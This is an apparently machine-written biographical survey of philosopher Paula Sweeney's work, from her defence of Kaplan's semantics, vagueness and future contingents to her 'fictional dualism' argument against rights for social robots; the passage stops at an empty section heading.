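# Paula Sweeney: from the philosophy of language to the ethics of social robots and digital persons

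## Education at St Andrews and the doctoral thesis on Kaplan (2005–2010)

Paula Sweeney is a senior lecturer in philosophy at the University of Aberdeen who works on social robots (robots that people respond to socially, whether or not they were designed for that) and on digital copies of real people. She trained in the philosophy of language, and everything on her publication list up to 2016 is in that field. Readers outside it know her mainly for "fictional dualism", her 2021 proposal that a social robot is a machine onto which people project a fictional character.

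Sweeney took all three of her degrees at the University of St Andrews: an MA in 2005, an MLitt in 2006 and a PhD on 25 June 2010, when she had already been teaching at Aberdeen for a year. Her University of Aberdeen staff page lists one doctoral supervisor, Crispin Wright, but the St Andrews research portal lists four for her thesis, *A defence of the Kaplanian theory of sentence truth*: Wright, Stewart Shapiro, François Recanati and Patrick Greenough. Wright was probably the lead supervisor, since the St Andrews repository also lists only him as adviser.

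Recanati stands out on that list because the thesis defends a conservative theory of meaning against a movement to which he belonged. The movement had a strong presence at St Andrews. The *Contextualism and Relativism* project at Arché, the university's philosophical research centre, began in 2008 and had held more than 70 seminars by August 2010. Its organisers named Recanati as one of the writers who hold that the literal content of speech depends on context almost everywhere. Sweeney was not one of the project's students, but its programme included the main subjects of her thesis, such as talk about the future and the meaning of vague words.

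### Kaplan's theory of indexicals

An indexical is a word such as "I", "here" or "now" whose reference depends on who uses it, where and when. The American philosopher David Kaplan gave the classic account of such words in *Demonstratives* (1989). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Demonstratives and Indexicals* describes it as by far the most influential theory of the subject, with almost all later work developing or responding to it. According to Sweeney, though, Kaplan himself thought of the job as book-keeping, a task that philosophers had put off as a complication when they first proposed to explain meaning through the conditions under which sentences are true.

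Kaplan distinguished character from content, both of which are ordinarily called "meaning". Character is the fixed rule associated with an expression. For "I", the rule is roughly that it refers to whoever is speaking. Content is what a speaker says by using the expression on a given occasion, and philosophers call the content of a whole sentence a proposition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an indexical's character stays the same while its content may change from one context to the next. Åkerman describes a character mathematically, as a function that takes certain features of the situation as input and returns a content.

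Suppose that Anna, who is in Aberdeen, and Ben, who is in Dundee, each say "I am in Aberdeen" at noon on Monday. The sentence has the same character in both mouths: the speaker is in Aberdeen at the time of speaking. The contexts differ. Kaplan represents a context as a list of parameters, so Anna's is ⟨Anna, Aberdeen, noon on Monday, the actual world⟩ and Ben's is ⟨Ben, Dundee, noon on Monday, the actual world⟩. Applying the rule to each list gives two contents:

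- from Anna's context, the proposition that Anna is in Aberdeen at noon on Monday;
- from Ben's context, the proposition that Ben is in Aberdeen at noon on Monday.

It remains to compare each proposition with the facts. Anna's is true and Ben's is false. (The place on the list does no work here, because the sentence does not contain "here".)

We can change the facts against which we judge a proposition without changing the proposition itself. If Ben says "I might have been in Aberdeen", the words "might have" direct us to another possible world, perhaps one in which he caught the morning train. We then ask whether Ben is in Aberdeen in that world, regardless of who is talking there. Kaplan argued for this in *Demonstratives*: the relevant individual is the one picked out in the context that produced the proposition, even when we judge the proposition under other circumstances. In *The utility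 of content-relativism* (2014), Sweeney therefore summarises the theory as making sentence truth "doubly relative", to a context that supplies a proposition and to a circumstance of evaluation that supplies a truth value.

### Contextualists and relativists

Philosophers agree that "I" and "today" depend on context, but they disagree about words that do not look like indexicals, such as "knows", "tasty" and "might". In one of Sweeney's examples, Joshua, who has not seen Sancho for an hour, says "Sancho might be in the kitchen". Suppose that a listener, Maria, can see Sancho in the garden. The table sets out four accounts of what Joshua has said and whether it is true.

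| View | What Joshua's words express | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Contextualism | That, by Joshua's information, Sancho might be in the kitchen | True, whoever assesses it |
| Nonindexical contextualism | That Sancho might be in the kitchen, judged by Joshua's information when he spoke | True, whoever assesses it |
| Truth-relativism | That Sancho might be in the kitchen, judged by the assessor's information | True for Joshua, false for Maria |
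| Content-relativism | A proposition about the information of whoever is assessing it | Joshua's proposition is true, Maria's is false |

Contextualism extends Kaplan's treatment of "I" to more words. Relativism departs further from Kaplan, because it allows a remark's truth, or even its content, to depend on the person assessing it, who may be far away or living years later.

Both camps appeal partly because they can account for disputes in which neither side seems mistaken, such as whether a dish is tasty. Relativists hold that the two parties can contradict each other without either making a mistake, because truth varies with the assessor. Contextualists hold that neither is mistaken because the parties are discussing different content. As Arché describes the field, the more conservative invariantists oppose both camps and hold that neither content nor truth shifts in these ways. They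 usually attribute the apparent variation to pragmatics, meaning what speakers convey beyond the literal meaning of their words.

### The charge about data

After a chapter of preliminaries, Sweeney's thesis turns to the contextualists and relativists together. In her abstract, she claims that their methods and data are "lacking" and so pose no serious challenge to Kaplan. The abstract gives no examples, but her 2014 article gives an idea of the data at issue and one way to doubt them.

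Relativists rely on cases of retraction. In one example, Ginger says that Fred might be practising his rumba. Bing replies that he has just seen Fred having lunch, and Ginger says, "Oh, I guess I was wrong." This is hard for a contextualist to explain, because contextualism treats Ginger's original claim as a true claim about her own information, which leaves her nothing to take back. A truth-relativist can say that the earlier claim is false given what Ginger now knows. Sweeney points out that Ginger could just as naturally have insisted that her claim was true, because for all she knew at the time Fred might have been dancing. Truth-relativism makes retraction the only proper response, so this second reply counts against it.

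This article is not a reliable guide to the thesis, though. By 2014 Sweeney was using the mixed pattern of replies as evidence that content-relativism may suit "might" better than its rivals do, while the 2010 abstract suggests she was then less receptive to the data.

An opponent can answer the charge by pointing out that finding fault with particular examples does not account for the contextualists' data. The organisers of Arché's project held that these data are powerful and "unquestionably call for account", even though the project's leader, Herman Cappelen, had himself argued against contextualism. If speakers really do accept a sentence in one setting and reject it in another, a defender of Kaplan has to explain why in each case, presumably by pragmatic means.

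Relativists can add that their view is, in the words of its best-known defender, John MacFarlane, a "testable, empirical hypothesis" about a given area of talk, in a passage that appears in *Relativism, Metasemantics, and the Future*. It predicts when speakers will feel entitled to assert something, when they will feel pressure to retract it and when they will take themselves to disagree. On this view, poor data are a reason to collect better data. Some researchers have since tried to do so, and the same paper cites Knobe and Yalcin as challenging whether the data are what relativists supposed. This gives Sweeney's suspicion some independent support in the case of relativism, but it does not show that the contextualists' evidence is also bad.

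A Kaplanian can also take this complaint only so far, because the case for Kaplan's own treatment of "I" and "you" draws on judgements about what speakers have said in imagined situations. Distrusting all such judgements would weaken both sides, so the Kaplanian has to argue that the ones used against Kaplan are unreliable or badly interpreted. Even if that argument succeeds, it removes an objection to Kaplan without showing that the familiar list of context-sensitive words is complete.

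### Answering machines and semantic pluralism

The third chapter deals with the complaint that Kaplan's theory fails even at its original purpose of explaining indexicals and demonstratives (words such as "this" and "that", which need a gesture or an intention to fix what they refer to). On Kaplan's account, "I am here now" is true whenever someone utters it, although the speaker could have been somewhere else. Critics have looked for counterexamples, and Stevens reports that they almost unanimously find Kaplan too restrictive about the contexts in which people can use such sentences.

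The standard counterexample is the recorded telephone message "I am not here now." A caller who hears it while the owner is out takes it to be true. But if the context is the moment of recording, when the owner was beside the machine, the message is false.

Sweeney published an answer with Dylan Dodd, *Indexicals and utterance production*, which appeared online on 26 May 2009, thirteen months before she received her doctorate. Dodd and Sweeney (2010) distinguish the agent of the context, who has something to communicate, from the mechanism the agent uses and from the tokening of the sentence, the event in which the sentence is produced. On this view, recording a message is only preparation, like painting a sign. The utterance takes place when the machine plays the message, and "now" refers to that time. They conclude, in the abstract on PhilPeople, that such cases do not require departing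 "significantly" from Kaplan's framework. The qualification matters because Kaplan restricted the contexts that count to those in which the agent is present at the place and time of the context, and anyone who calls the recorded message true seems bound to loosen that restriction.

After defending indexicals, Sweeney develops in the same chapter what she calls a form of semantic pluralism, which she takes to be "entirely compatible" with Kaplan. The abstract does not define the term. The best available guide to what she meant is her 2014 article, which works out the idea that one utterance can express several propositions.

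The example there comes from the philosopher Andy Egan. A preacher, Horton, calls out "Jesus loves you" to a crowd that includes Frank and Daniel, and means it of each of them individually. Egan argued that Kaplan's theory can deliver only a general proposition about the group, and that we need the listeners' own contexts to get the individual ones. Sweeney replies that Egan has confused two senses of "context". There is only one concrete situation in which Horton speaks, but a context in Kaplan's technical sense is a list of parameters, and nothing in the theory limits an utterance to a single list. Horton intends to address Frank and also intends to address Daniel, so there are at least two lists:

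- ⟨Horton, time, place, intention directed at Frank⟩
- ⟨Horton, time, place, intention directed at Daniel⟩

Each directing intention yields its own proposition by the ordinary rule for "you". Kaplan had said explicitly that a speaker can have several such intentions at once. Horton does not have to know the people he is addressing. If he puts the words on a billboard, it is enough that he intends to address whoever reads it. Sweeney also allows a reading on which Horton expresses one very long proposition that mentions everybody in turn.

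### Talk about the future

In her fourth chapter, Sweeney applies this model to future contingents, statements about events that may or may not happen. They raise a puzzle that goes back to antiquity, and the usual example is "There will be a sea battle tomorrow". If it is already a fact that the battle will happen, it seems that nobody can prevent it. By the reasoning set out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents*, if somebody can still prevent the battle, it cannot yet be a fact that it will happen.

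MacFarlane had turned the puzzle into an argument for relativism in 2003. If the future really is open, history could continue with the fleets fighting or with them staying in port. The day before, the prediction that they will fight seems neither true nor false. Once they have fought, people look back and say it was true when the speaker made it. MacFarlane wanted to respect both reactions, and concluded that the truth of the prediction depends on when someone assesses it.

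In the abstract, Sweeney claims that the Kaplanian model in her third chapter can accommodate such talk. The version she later published keeps truth absolute but allows more than one content. If there are two possible histories ahead, there are two lists of parameters and so two propositions, each definitely true or definitely false. Her article *Future Contingents, Indeterminacy and Context* (2015) is devoted to the subject.

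### Vague words and the heap

The last chapter of the thesis concerns vagueness, the lack of a sharp boundary between the cases to which a word applies and those to which it does not. "Tall", "bald" and "heap" are all vague, and the trouble they cause is easiest to see in the ancient puzzle of the heap, or sorites:

1. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap.
2. For any number *n*, if *n* grains make a heap, then *n* − 1 grains make a heap.
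3. Therefore, after 9,999 applications of the second premise, one grain makes a heap.

The conclusion is absurd but the logic looks faultless, so the second premise seems suspect. It is a case of what philosophers call the principle of tolerance, the idea that a small enough change never affects whether a vague word applies. But denying the premise seems to commit us to an exact number of grains at which a heap stops being a heap.

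Contextualists try to explain why the premise is tempting although it is false. On a typical account, the standard for "heap" shifts as we go along the series. Whenever we consider two neighbouring piles together, we adopt a standard that treats them alike, so we never find the boundary where we are looking. The argument works only if a single standard treats every neighbouring pair alike, and none does. Delia Graff Fara, whose version Sweeney later discussed in a co-written 2011 chapter, attributed the shifts to changes in our practical interests.

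Arché's researchers collected some of the difficulties. One, which they credit to Heck and Stanley, is that we can state the puzzle so that the vague word keeps the same meaning throughout. Someone who says "If this pile is a heap, then so is that one, and so is the next" uses "heap" only once, and "so is" carries over whatever it meant the first time. The argument seems just as persuasive in this form, although it is not obvious how the standard for "heap" could shift, as the contextualist says it does. The researchers also asked whether a person who reasons through the puzzle must change context at all, since somebody might accept the second premise as a general statement without looking at any piles.

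In the abstract, Sweeney says she will defend Kaplan in the earlier chapters, but only that she will "consider" the contextualist accounts. St Andrews restricted the electronic copy of her thesis until 22 June 2015, and by then she had returned to vagueness in more than one publication. Contextualism about vagueness still has defenders. Beevers (2024), in *Vagueness, conditionals, and context-sensitivity*, argues that practically all vague language covertly depends on context.

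## Language research and leadership at Aberdeen (2009–2022)

Sweeney joined the University of Aberdeen in 2009. Her doctorate dates from June 2010, so she probably arrived with the thesis unfinished or unexamined, although an older version of her staff page places the doctorate before the move.

Sweeney's supervisor, Crispin Wright, also worked at Aberdeen. He held the Regius Chair of Logic and directed the Northern Institute of Philosophy there, according to his CV on the website of IUSS Pavia, an Italian university (*Prof. Crispin Wright*, 2025). Sweeney was his co-investigator on *Relativism and Rational Tolerance*, a project that received £250,000 from the Leverhulme Trust, according to the University of Aberdeen.

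The project was active by December 2012, when Aberdeen hosted its second workshop. Sweeney spoke there on "Realism and retraction", and the Scots Philosophical Association's *Relativism and Rational Tolerance II* (2012) lists her as a member of the Northern Institute. She spoke again at the third workshop in July 2013, alongside the relativist John MacFarlane. Four of the nine speakers at the two events came from the institute, so it was probably the project's base. Talks such as "Tolerating Faultless Disagreement", listed in the Scots Philosophical Association's *Relativism and Rational Tolerance III* (2013), suggest that the project aimed to find out whether relativism can explain disputes in which nobody is mistaken, and how people in such disputes should regard each other.

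### Recorded messages

Sweeney's article with Dylan Dodd on the message "I am not here now" appeared in print in September 2010. Dodd and Sweeney place the utterance at the moment of playback and distinguish the agent of the context from the speaker. They apply the same distinctions to a note stuck on a door. Sweeney later used a billboard to illustrate the point about agents. The person whose intentions matter is the one who wants to communicate something with the billboard, who need not be the person who paints it.

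Stevens had argued in 2009 that it is at least as natural to say that the owner makes the utterance while recording the message. If he is right, Dodd and Sweeney have put the utterance at the wrong time and need another way to make the message true. Ordinary usage does not clearly support either position, since people have no settled view about when the writer of a note "says" what is on it.

### Does the 2014 article soften her opposition to relativism?

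*The Utility of Content-Relativism* deals with the most radical view Sweeney opposed in her thesis. Content-relativists hold that the content of a remark can depend partly on who is assessing it. The view is absurd when applied to "I". If Caitlin says "I am wearing red shoes today" in 2012 and John assesses her remark in 2030, then on this view she said something about John's shoes.

Sweeney tests the view by asking whether it would be useful to speak a language that worked like this. People have to answer for what they say, so they normally want control over its content. She considers two kinds of situation in which a speaker might have reason to give up that control. In "content interpretation", another person's context would settle the content just as well as the speaker's. She puts Andy Egan's case of the preacher here, but rejects it because the preacher's own intentions settle the content.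 In "content enhancement", the speaker knows that her own context is deficient and that a better one exists.

Sweeney thinks "might" fits the second description. When Ginger says that Fred might be practising his rumba, she usually wants to know what Fred is doing. She reports the state of her own information and in effect asks others for theirs. Bing, who has just seen Fred having lunch, takes the remark as a claim about what his own information allows, rejects it, and thereby tells Ginger what she wanted to know. On the content-relativist analysis, Ginger has expressed at least two propositions:

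- that Fred's practising is compatible with what she knew when she spoke, which is permanently true;
- that it is compatible with what she knows after Bing's reply, which is permanently false.

She can therefore stand by her remark or take it back.

This softens Sweeney's position in her thesis, where she dismissed the relativists' data as no serious challenge to Kaplan. The change is limited, because her conclusion depends on our wanting to explain both of Ginger's replies, and she still rejects the truth-relativist's account of them and defends Kaplan on "you". Sweeney also remarks that Ginger could perhaps not give both replies together, but it is unclear why she shouldn't if she has expressed one true proposition and one false one.

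### Talk about tomorrow

The 2014 article also outlines the argument that Sweeney develops in *Future Contingents, Indeterminacy and Context* (2015). The background is a view of time in which several equally real histories branch off from the present. In *Facing the Future*, Nuel Belnap and colleagues had asked how anyone can assert that lightning will strike the church spire tomorrow if it strikes in one history but not in another. The assertion seems as defective as saying "It is pink" when there is nothing for "it" to refer to.

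In *Future Contingents and Relative Truth* (2003), MacFarlane argued that nothing about the moment of speaking singles out one of the histories. Under a rule he adapted from Belnap, a prediction is true, as assessed at a given moment, if it comes true in every history that runs through both that moment and the moment of speaking. Both histories qualify on the day of the prediction, but only one does after the event, so the prediction's truth can depend on when someone assesses it.

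Sweeney objects that both Belnap and MacFarlane assume the sentence has a single complete content. "Tomorrow" is an indexical and has to pick out one thing, but if time branches, there is a tomorrow in each history. She therefore adds the history to Kaplan's list of parameters, which gives a separate proposition for each history. All that remains unsettled is which of them counts as *the* proposition expressed.

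Sweeney accepts that on this account we express countless propositions whenever we talk about the future, and that we are likely to be confused about what we have said. She calls this unwelcome but thinks we should expect it if the world is so indeterminate. A relativist can reply more simply that "tomorrow" names a date and both histories contain that date. If so, the histories differ in what happens on that date, and there is no need for a second proposition.

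*The Role of the Sentence-Tokened* (2016), a ten-page paper, responds to MacFarlane again. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, Sweeney distinguishes the act of uttering from the sentence-tokened, a product of that act, and suggests that this product is plausibly the source of the intuitions behind his relativism. She argues that a Kaplanian can accommodate those intuitions, so by 2016 she was again defending Kaplan, at least against truth-relativism.

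### Tolerance and the forced march

The "tolerance" in the title of the Leverhulme project is an attitude towards people, but Sweeney's three papers on vagueness, published between 2011 and 2016, centre on a different sense of the word used in that field. *Contextualism and the Principle of Tolerance* (2015) starts from Wright's 1976 definition, on which a word is tolerant if large differences in some respect can affect whether it applies but some small enough difference never does.

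Her example is a line of 100,000 men. The first has no hair, each man after him has one more hair than the man before, and the last has 99,999. If "bald" is tolerant, then by the reasoning of the heap puzzle we have to call the last man bald too, even though he has a full head of hair.

Contextualists often discuss a version called the forced march, in which a speaker walks along the line and gives a verdict on each man. To show that she understands "bald", she has to call the first man bald and the last man not bald. But tolerance forbids her to change her verdict between one man and the next, so she must break one rule or the other.

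Contextualists respond to the paradox by weakening tolerance. They hold only that a speaker cannot correctly judge two neighbours in the line differently when she considers them together *in a single context*. She may change her verdict somewhere along the line, provided that the context changes at the same moment. Contextualists disagree about what changes the context.

According to the Diversity Reading List's summary of *Shifting Sands* (Graff Fara 2000), Fara held that "expensive" means "costs significantly more than the norm", and that our practical interests determine which differences are significant. A shopper comparing two coats priced a penny apart normally has no interest in the penny, so she counts either both coats as expensive or neither. Fara thought that each context contains a sharp boundary but that we can never find it.

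Sweeney and Elia Zardini examined this theory in *Vagueness and Practical Interest*, a chapter that follows Fara's own in the collection by Égré and Klinedinst (2011). They write in the abstract that some of their observations concern only Fara's version, while others apply to every contextualist theory of a certain type. In the 2015 article, Sweeney refers the reader to another work, probably this chapter, for the "ad hoc features" of Fara's theory.

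### Shapiro's scorecard

In the 2015 article, Sweeney argues mainly against Stewart Shapiro, who had been one of her thesis supervisors. Shapiro holds that a competent speaker may go either way on a borderline case, and that the speaker's judgement then determines whether the word applies. Suppose the speaker calls man 974 bald and man 975 not bald. To stop this from creating a boundary, Shapiro borrows David Lewis's idea of a conversational scorecard, a running record of what the participants accept.

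In Lewis's example, people accept "France is hexagonal" and later refuse to accept "Italy is boot-shaped". The refusal raises the standard of precision, which removes the remark about France from the record. Shapiro thinks that calling man 975 not bald likewise removes "Man 974 is bald" and a few earlier verdicts. The record therefore never shows one man as bald and his neighbour as not bald.

Sweeney replies that Lewis specified what shifts and how the participants can tell, whereas Shapiro does neither. She tries two repairs on his behalf.

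One option is to suppose that anyone who says "Man 975 is not bald" *presupposes* that man 974 is not bald, which clashes with the earlier verdict. But nothing about a scorecard explains why a presupposition should override an assertion. Nor is this a presupposition in the usual sense. Someone who says that the Queen of England is rich and someone who denies it both take for granted that there is exactly one queen, whereas someone who denies that man 975 is not bald does not take for granted that man 974 is not bald.

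The other repair appeals to what the speaker is disposed to say. Once she has changed her verdict, she would take back what she said about man 974 if asked, which explains why the later verdict takes precedence. But if the scorecard records her new disposition to call man 974 not bald while man 973 is still recorded as bald, the boundary reappears one place earlier, and removing more verdicts only moves it further back.

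Shapiro could answer that the scorecard records only the speaker's dispositions, and that being disposed to call man 974 not bald is different from judging that he is not bald. Sweeney thinks Shapiro would then have to explain how dispositions relate to judgements, because on his view baldness in borderline cases depends on judgement. The answer also leaves her more general complaint that the forced march is unlike Lewis's example. Lewis describes a single standard that takes different values in different contexts, whereas in the forced march two rules conflict within every context, and the only reason to posit a shift is to preserve one of them.

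### Contextual Intolerance

Sweeney instead proposes giving up tolerance. She imagines a speaker who takes nothing back and insists that, for present purposes, man 974 is the last bald man. This speaker does not seem to misunderstand "bald", since he knows that he has to stop applying the word somewhere in the borderline area. Someone who respects tolerance all the way to man 100,000 plainly misunderstands the word.

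Sweeney draws support from Mark Sainsbury, who argued that a vague concept never requires us to treat two nearly identical cases differently, and that people wrongly infer that it forbids us to. She replaces tolerance with two permissions. A speaker who competently judges a borderline man to be bald may judge the next man to be either bald or not bald. Sweeney also adds a judge to Kaplan's list of agent, place, time and world, so the truth of "Man 938 is bald" can vary with who is judging and on what occasion.

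Sweeney calls this theory Contextual Intolerance. The premise that generates the paradox is false on it, and she explains its appeal by two confusions. People mistake "may judge the next man likewise" for "must". They also run together two claims about boundaries:

- In every context, there is some man who is bald while the next man is not. (Sweeney accepts this.)
- There is some man who, in every context, is bald while the next man is not. (Sweeney rejects this.)

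She says these considerations take us only "some of the way" towards explaining the paradox's appeal, and she does not choose between contextualism and relativism as the semantics for vague words.

The theory keeps Shapiro's assumption that a competent judgement about a borderline case is true in its context. Åkerman (2012) questions that assumption in his survey *Contextualist theories of vagueness*. A judgement can be acceptable without being true, especially when the speaker was forced to make it without adequate grounds. If so, we can excuse the speaker in the forced march without supposing that her verdicts determine who is bald. The claim that every context contains a boundary also faces a difficulty, because some speakers reach the middle of the line and decline to answer. Sweeney counts this as a change of verdict, but being unsure whether a man is bald does not make him not bald.

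### The no-proposition view

Hesitant speakers are at the centre of *The No-Proposition View of Vagueness* (2016), in which Sweeney starts from how people behave and treats a solution to the paradox as a by-product. Her example is a series of 100 patches running from red to orange. When Aaron calls patch 50 red and Aidan calls it not red, three things are typical:

- *Liberality*: each accepts that a speaker could go either way.
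- *Indubitability*: neither takes the other's answer as a reason to doubt his own, and they pass the difference off with a shrug.
- *Rejection agnosticism*: either may decline to answer, because he does not accept that there is a fact to be found.

Sweeney argues that rival theories do not predict this. Epistemicists hold that vague words have sharp boundaries that we cannot know. But people behave differently when they judge by eye whether a Christmas tree is under two metres tall. Near the limit, they hold back for fear of error and object if someone else answers confidently. Other philosophers hold that the meaning of a vague word is incomplete. Against this view, she uses Timothy Williamson's invented word "dommal". We know only that all dogs are dommals and all dommals are mammals. People do not feel free to decide whether a cat is a dommal, as they do with patch 50.

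Her own explanation depends on a distinction between judgements and verdicts. A person who says "That is red" may be judging that the thing is red, or may be giving a verdict for some other reason, like a paint shop owner who must put every tin on either the red or the orange shelf. Sweeney argues that only verdicts are possible in the borderline area, which is why a speaker who says "red" and "orange" with equal confidence along the whole series seems not to understand the words.

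According to the argument, a sentence such as "Patch 50 is red" expresses a proposition only if competent people are disposed, in good conditions, to judge the patch red or to judge it not red. In a borderline case, it is intrinsically uncertain whether the patch is red, and this uncertainty rules out either judgement. The sentence therefore expresses no proposition, much like "That book was written by Wittgenstein" said in a room with no books. Along the series, the first sentences are true, the middle ones express nothing that could be true or false, and the last ones are false. The premise that each true sentence is followed by another true one fails where a true sentence is followed by one that expresses no proposition.

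This breaks sharply with the 2015 article, although Sweeney does not present it as a break. On the earlier view, a speaker could judge a borderline man bald and thereby make it true in her context that he was. In 2016 Sweeney calls it a "misconception" that various judgements are permissible in such cases, since in her view none is possible. The later view fits hesitation and shrugging much better, but it still seems to let a single shade of difference matter. If the series passes from sentences that express propositions to sentences that do not, there seems to be a first patch at which this happens. Sweeney assumes that there are no partial judgements. She mentions that one could drop this assumption and require a certain level of certainty, but that level would need a boundary too.

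### Head of School

Sweeney became Head of Philosophy and Deputy Head of School in 2015, and was Head of the School of Divinity, History, Philosophy and Art History from 2016 to 2022. The two 2016 articles were her last in the philosophy of language, and the University of Aberdeen lists no further publication by her until 2020. Her headship probably explains much of that gap.

She has also held several posts outside the University of Aberdeen, which the university dates only to "recent years". She was a member of the Peer Review College of the Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC), whose members assess applications for research funding, and an elected board member of the British Philosophical Association. She was also an appointed trustee of the trust associated with *Thought: A Journal of Philosophy* and an external examiner at Lancaster University and at St Andrews.

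## The move to social robots and the case against robot rights (2020–2024)

Sweeney changed subject while she was head of school, and her teaching record helps date the change. The University of Aberdeen lists courses on Wittgenstein in 2015, on logic and the philosophy of time in 2016, and only an introductory course, *Controversial Questions*, in 2017. By 2020 she was teaching *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, along with feminist philosophy.

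Her first publications after the gap, *Nostalgia Reconsidered* (2020) and *Mourning the Death of Michael Besso* (2021), were about emotion and time. Besso was a friend of Albert Einstein, and the eternalism in the second paper's subtitle, *Eternalism as Therapy*, is the view that past, present and future are equally real. Her first article on robots appeared online on 8 April 2021, so the two interests overlapped.

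Four months later, on 4 August, three members of Aberdeen's Centre for Commercial Law, Cserne, Ducato and Živković (2021), published a response to the European Union's proposed AI Act, *Commentary to the Commission's proposal for the AI Act*. Sweeney was one of seven colleagues who supplied comments. Cserne et al. called for a ban on large-scale emotion recognition in public places and for a right to contest an AI system's decisions. They did not discuss social robots or identify Sweeney's comments, so the document reveals little about her views.

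Sweeney has said more publicly about what interests her in robots than about why she left the philosophy of language. The author note for her *Social Robots* describes her as "gripped by philosophical questions" about robots and other social technologies. On her University of Aberdeen page, she wrote that some of these questions are ethical, but that she is often interested in traditional philosophical questions "reconsidered in light of these new entities". The philosopher John Danaher interviewed her in December 2022 for the Philosophical Disquisitions episode *Fictional Dualism and Social Robots* (2022). In his show notes, he mentions her background in the philosophy of language and her recent turn to the applied ethics of technology, but gives no reason for the turn.

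### Evidence of empathy

Sweeney (2021), in *A fictional dualism model of social robots*, asks whether people's emotional attachment to robots is a reason to give robots rights. She starts with evidence that the attachment is real. Designers sometimes intend it, as with PARO, a therapeutic robot shaped like a baby seal that responds to touch and voice and reduces stress in patients and their carers. In other cases it is unintended. Some owners of the Roomba, a vacuum cleaner with no face, name it, talk to it and feel distressed when it gets stuck in a corner.

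The US military tested an insect-like robot that cleared landmines by setting them off. When it lost a leg in an explosion, it carried on with the others. The journalist Joel Garreau reported in 2007 that the colonel in charge called the test inhumane and stopped it because he could not stand watching the burned machine drag itself along on its last leg.

Sweeney also relies on a workshop that the robot ethicist Kate Darling ran with Hannes Gassert at a conference in Geneva. They gave groups of people Pleos, robotic dinosaurs about the size of a small cat. After the groups had played with them, Darling and Gassert asked them to tie up, strike and "kill" the robots. Many participants refused, and some shielded the robots from others in their group. One woman took out her Pleo's battery and later admitted she had wanted to "spare it the pain". Darling and Gassert could persuade the groups to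 sacrifice only one Pleo, although everyone knew the robots were simulating pain. Sweeney notes that the word "kill" may itself have encouraged people to think of the robots as alive.

These cases show that some people react strongly to robots, which is all Sweeney needs at this stage, but not how common the reaction is or how long it lasts. She argues that empathy distinguishes these reactions from other attachments. People can be sad when someone damages their wedding ring or favourite bicycle, but they do not feel empathy for the object.

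### Four views of what the feeling means

Sweeney sets her own position against four others:

- **Darling** takes our distress as a sign that we find the destruction of social robots morally repugnant, and thinks we should consider protecting them by law.
- **Joanna Bryson** takes it as a warning. Designers should avoid human-like features and present robots as tools.
- **Sven Nyholm** suggests that a robot may appear to have humanity. Out of respect for humanity itself, we should then value the appearance and avoid treating the robot merely as a means.
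- **Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel** want moral standing to depend more on how we relate to a thing than on its inner properties. Coeckelbergh says we can remain agnostic about what "really" goes on inside a robot.

Writers who favour protection often compare robots with domestic animals. Sweeney accepts that the colonel might feel the same for a wounded robot as for a wounded sniffer dog, but she argues that this does not oblige him to put the two in the same category. Anyone who derives rights from the feeling has to show that it is morally significant, and she thinks her opponents have assumed this.

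### The fictional overlay

Her alternative is to think of social robots as "mechanical objects with fictional overlays". When adults read a novel or watch a film, the author has largely created the characters for them. A child with a teddy bear has to imagine its thoughts and feelings herself, because the toy contributes little beyond its looks. Sweeney thinks dealing with a robot falls between the two. The designers provide the movements, sounds and appearance, sometimes without meaning to suggest a character, and the user imagines the rest. For example, someone who pities a Roomba stuck under the sofa has imagined that it wants to get out.

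The argument against rights then goes as follows:

1. Our empathy for a robot is directed at a character we have imagined.
2. Empathy for a fictional character, however strong, gives us no reason to grant the character rights. Few people would stop novelists from harming their characters because readers find it upsetting.
3. Therefore, our empathy for a robot gives us no reason to grant the robot rights.

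Unlike Bryson, Sweeney does not want people to suppress the feeling. A patient can enjoy PARO's company and still remember that it is a machine. She describes this as toggling between two aspects of the same thing, and thinks it gives us the benefits of attachment without the obligations.

Much of this assumes that robots feel nothing. Sweeney suggests in a footnote that people may also invent motives and emotions for animals. If so, a dog can have a fictional overlay too, but we still owe it decent treatment because it can suffer. The overlay explains why we pity the Roomba, but we owe it nothing because it has no feelings. Sweeney accepts that what goes on inside a robot still matters. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel dispute that this should be the test of moral standing, so her model offers another explanation of attachment but doesn't refute their account.

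The explanation can also be tested. Tobias Flattery (2023) points out in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights* that Sweeney calls her theory metaphysical although its central claims are empirical. Roomba owners may imagine a character, or they may just react to the way the robot moves.

The psychologist Herbert Clark and the linguist Kerstin Fischer proposed a similar account in *Social robots as depictions of social agents* (2023). They argue that people understand a social robot as a depiction, much as they understand a puppet, and engage with the character it depicts while knowing that the robot is an artefact. Their account gives a larger role to the people who make the depiction, whereas Sweeney holds that the user mainly creates the character.

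### Two objections

Sweeney considers the objection that a robot, unlike a character in a novel, has a body. When someone stabs James Bond in the leg, nothing is damaged, but when teenagers pull the limbs off a robot, they break a real object. She agrees that this is unpleasant to watch, just as it is unpleasant to watch people smash the windows of a house due for demolition.

Sweeney denies that repulsion is a sufficient reason for a ban. A liberal society permits extreme tattoos and some swearing but forbids public urination. When it forbids distasteful behaviour, it is usually because there is a case that the behaviour causes significant *indirect* harm. She thinks that case is weak for robots, because onlookers can remind themselves that the robot's "pain" is no more real than pain in a play fight.

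Some onlookers, however, may be unable to distinguish the machine from the character, including people with dementia who use PARO. This is a reason to protect those patients from distressing scenes, but it does not follow that the robot should have rights.

The other objection is that fictional dualism is only a way of thinking about robots, and how we think about a thing cannot change its moral standing. Sweeney replies that in this case it can, because robots are just beginning to enter our lives and it is arguably "up to us" how to categorise them. She quotes Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio, who also hold that how people will think about robots is not yet settled.

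Sweeney chose fictional dualism partly for a practical reason. PARO comforts people who cannot look after a living thing. If it had the rights of a living thing, somebody would have to check that its users were not abusing it, and this regulation would hinder useful care.

This reply involves a large concession. If we can choose the category, Coeckelbergh and Gunkel can recommend a different one, and the dispute becomes about which choice has better consequences. A narrow rule against torturing robots for fun would also place a much smaller burden on care homes than the full protection Sweeney describes. The reply works best if it covers only things without feelings, since reclassifying a dog would not make hurting it any less wrong.

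### Does cruelty to robots breed cruelty to people?

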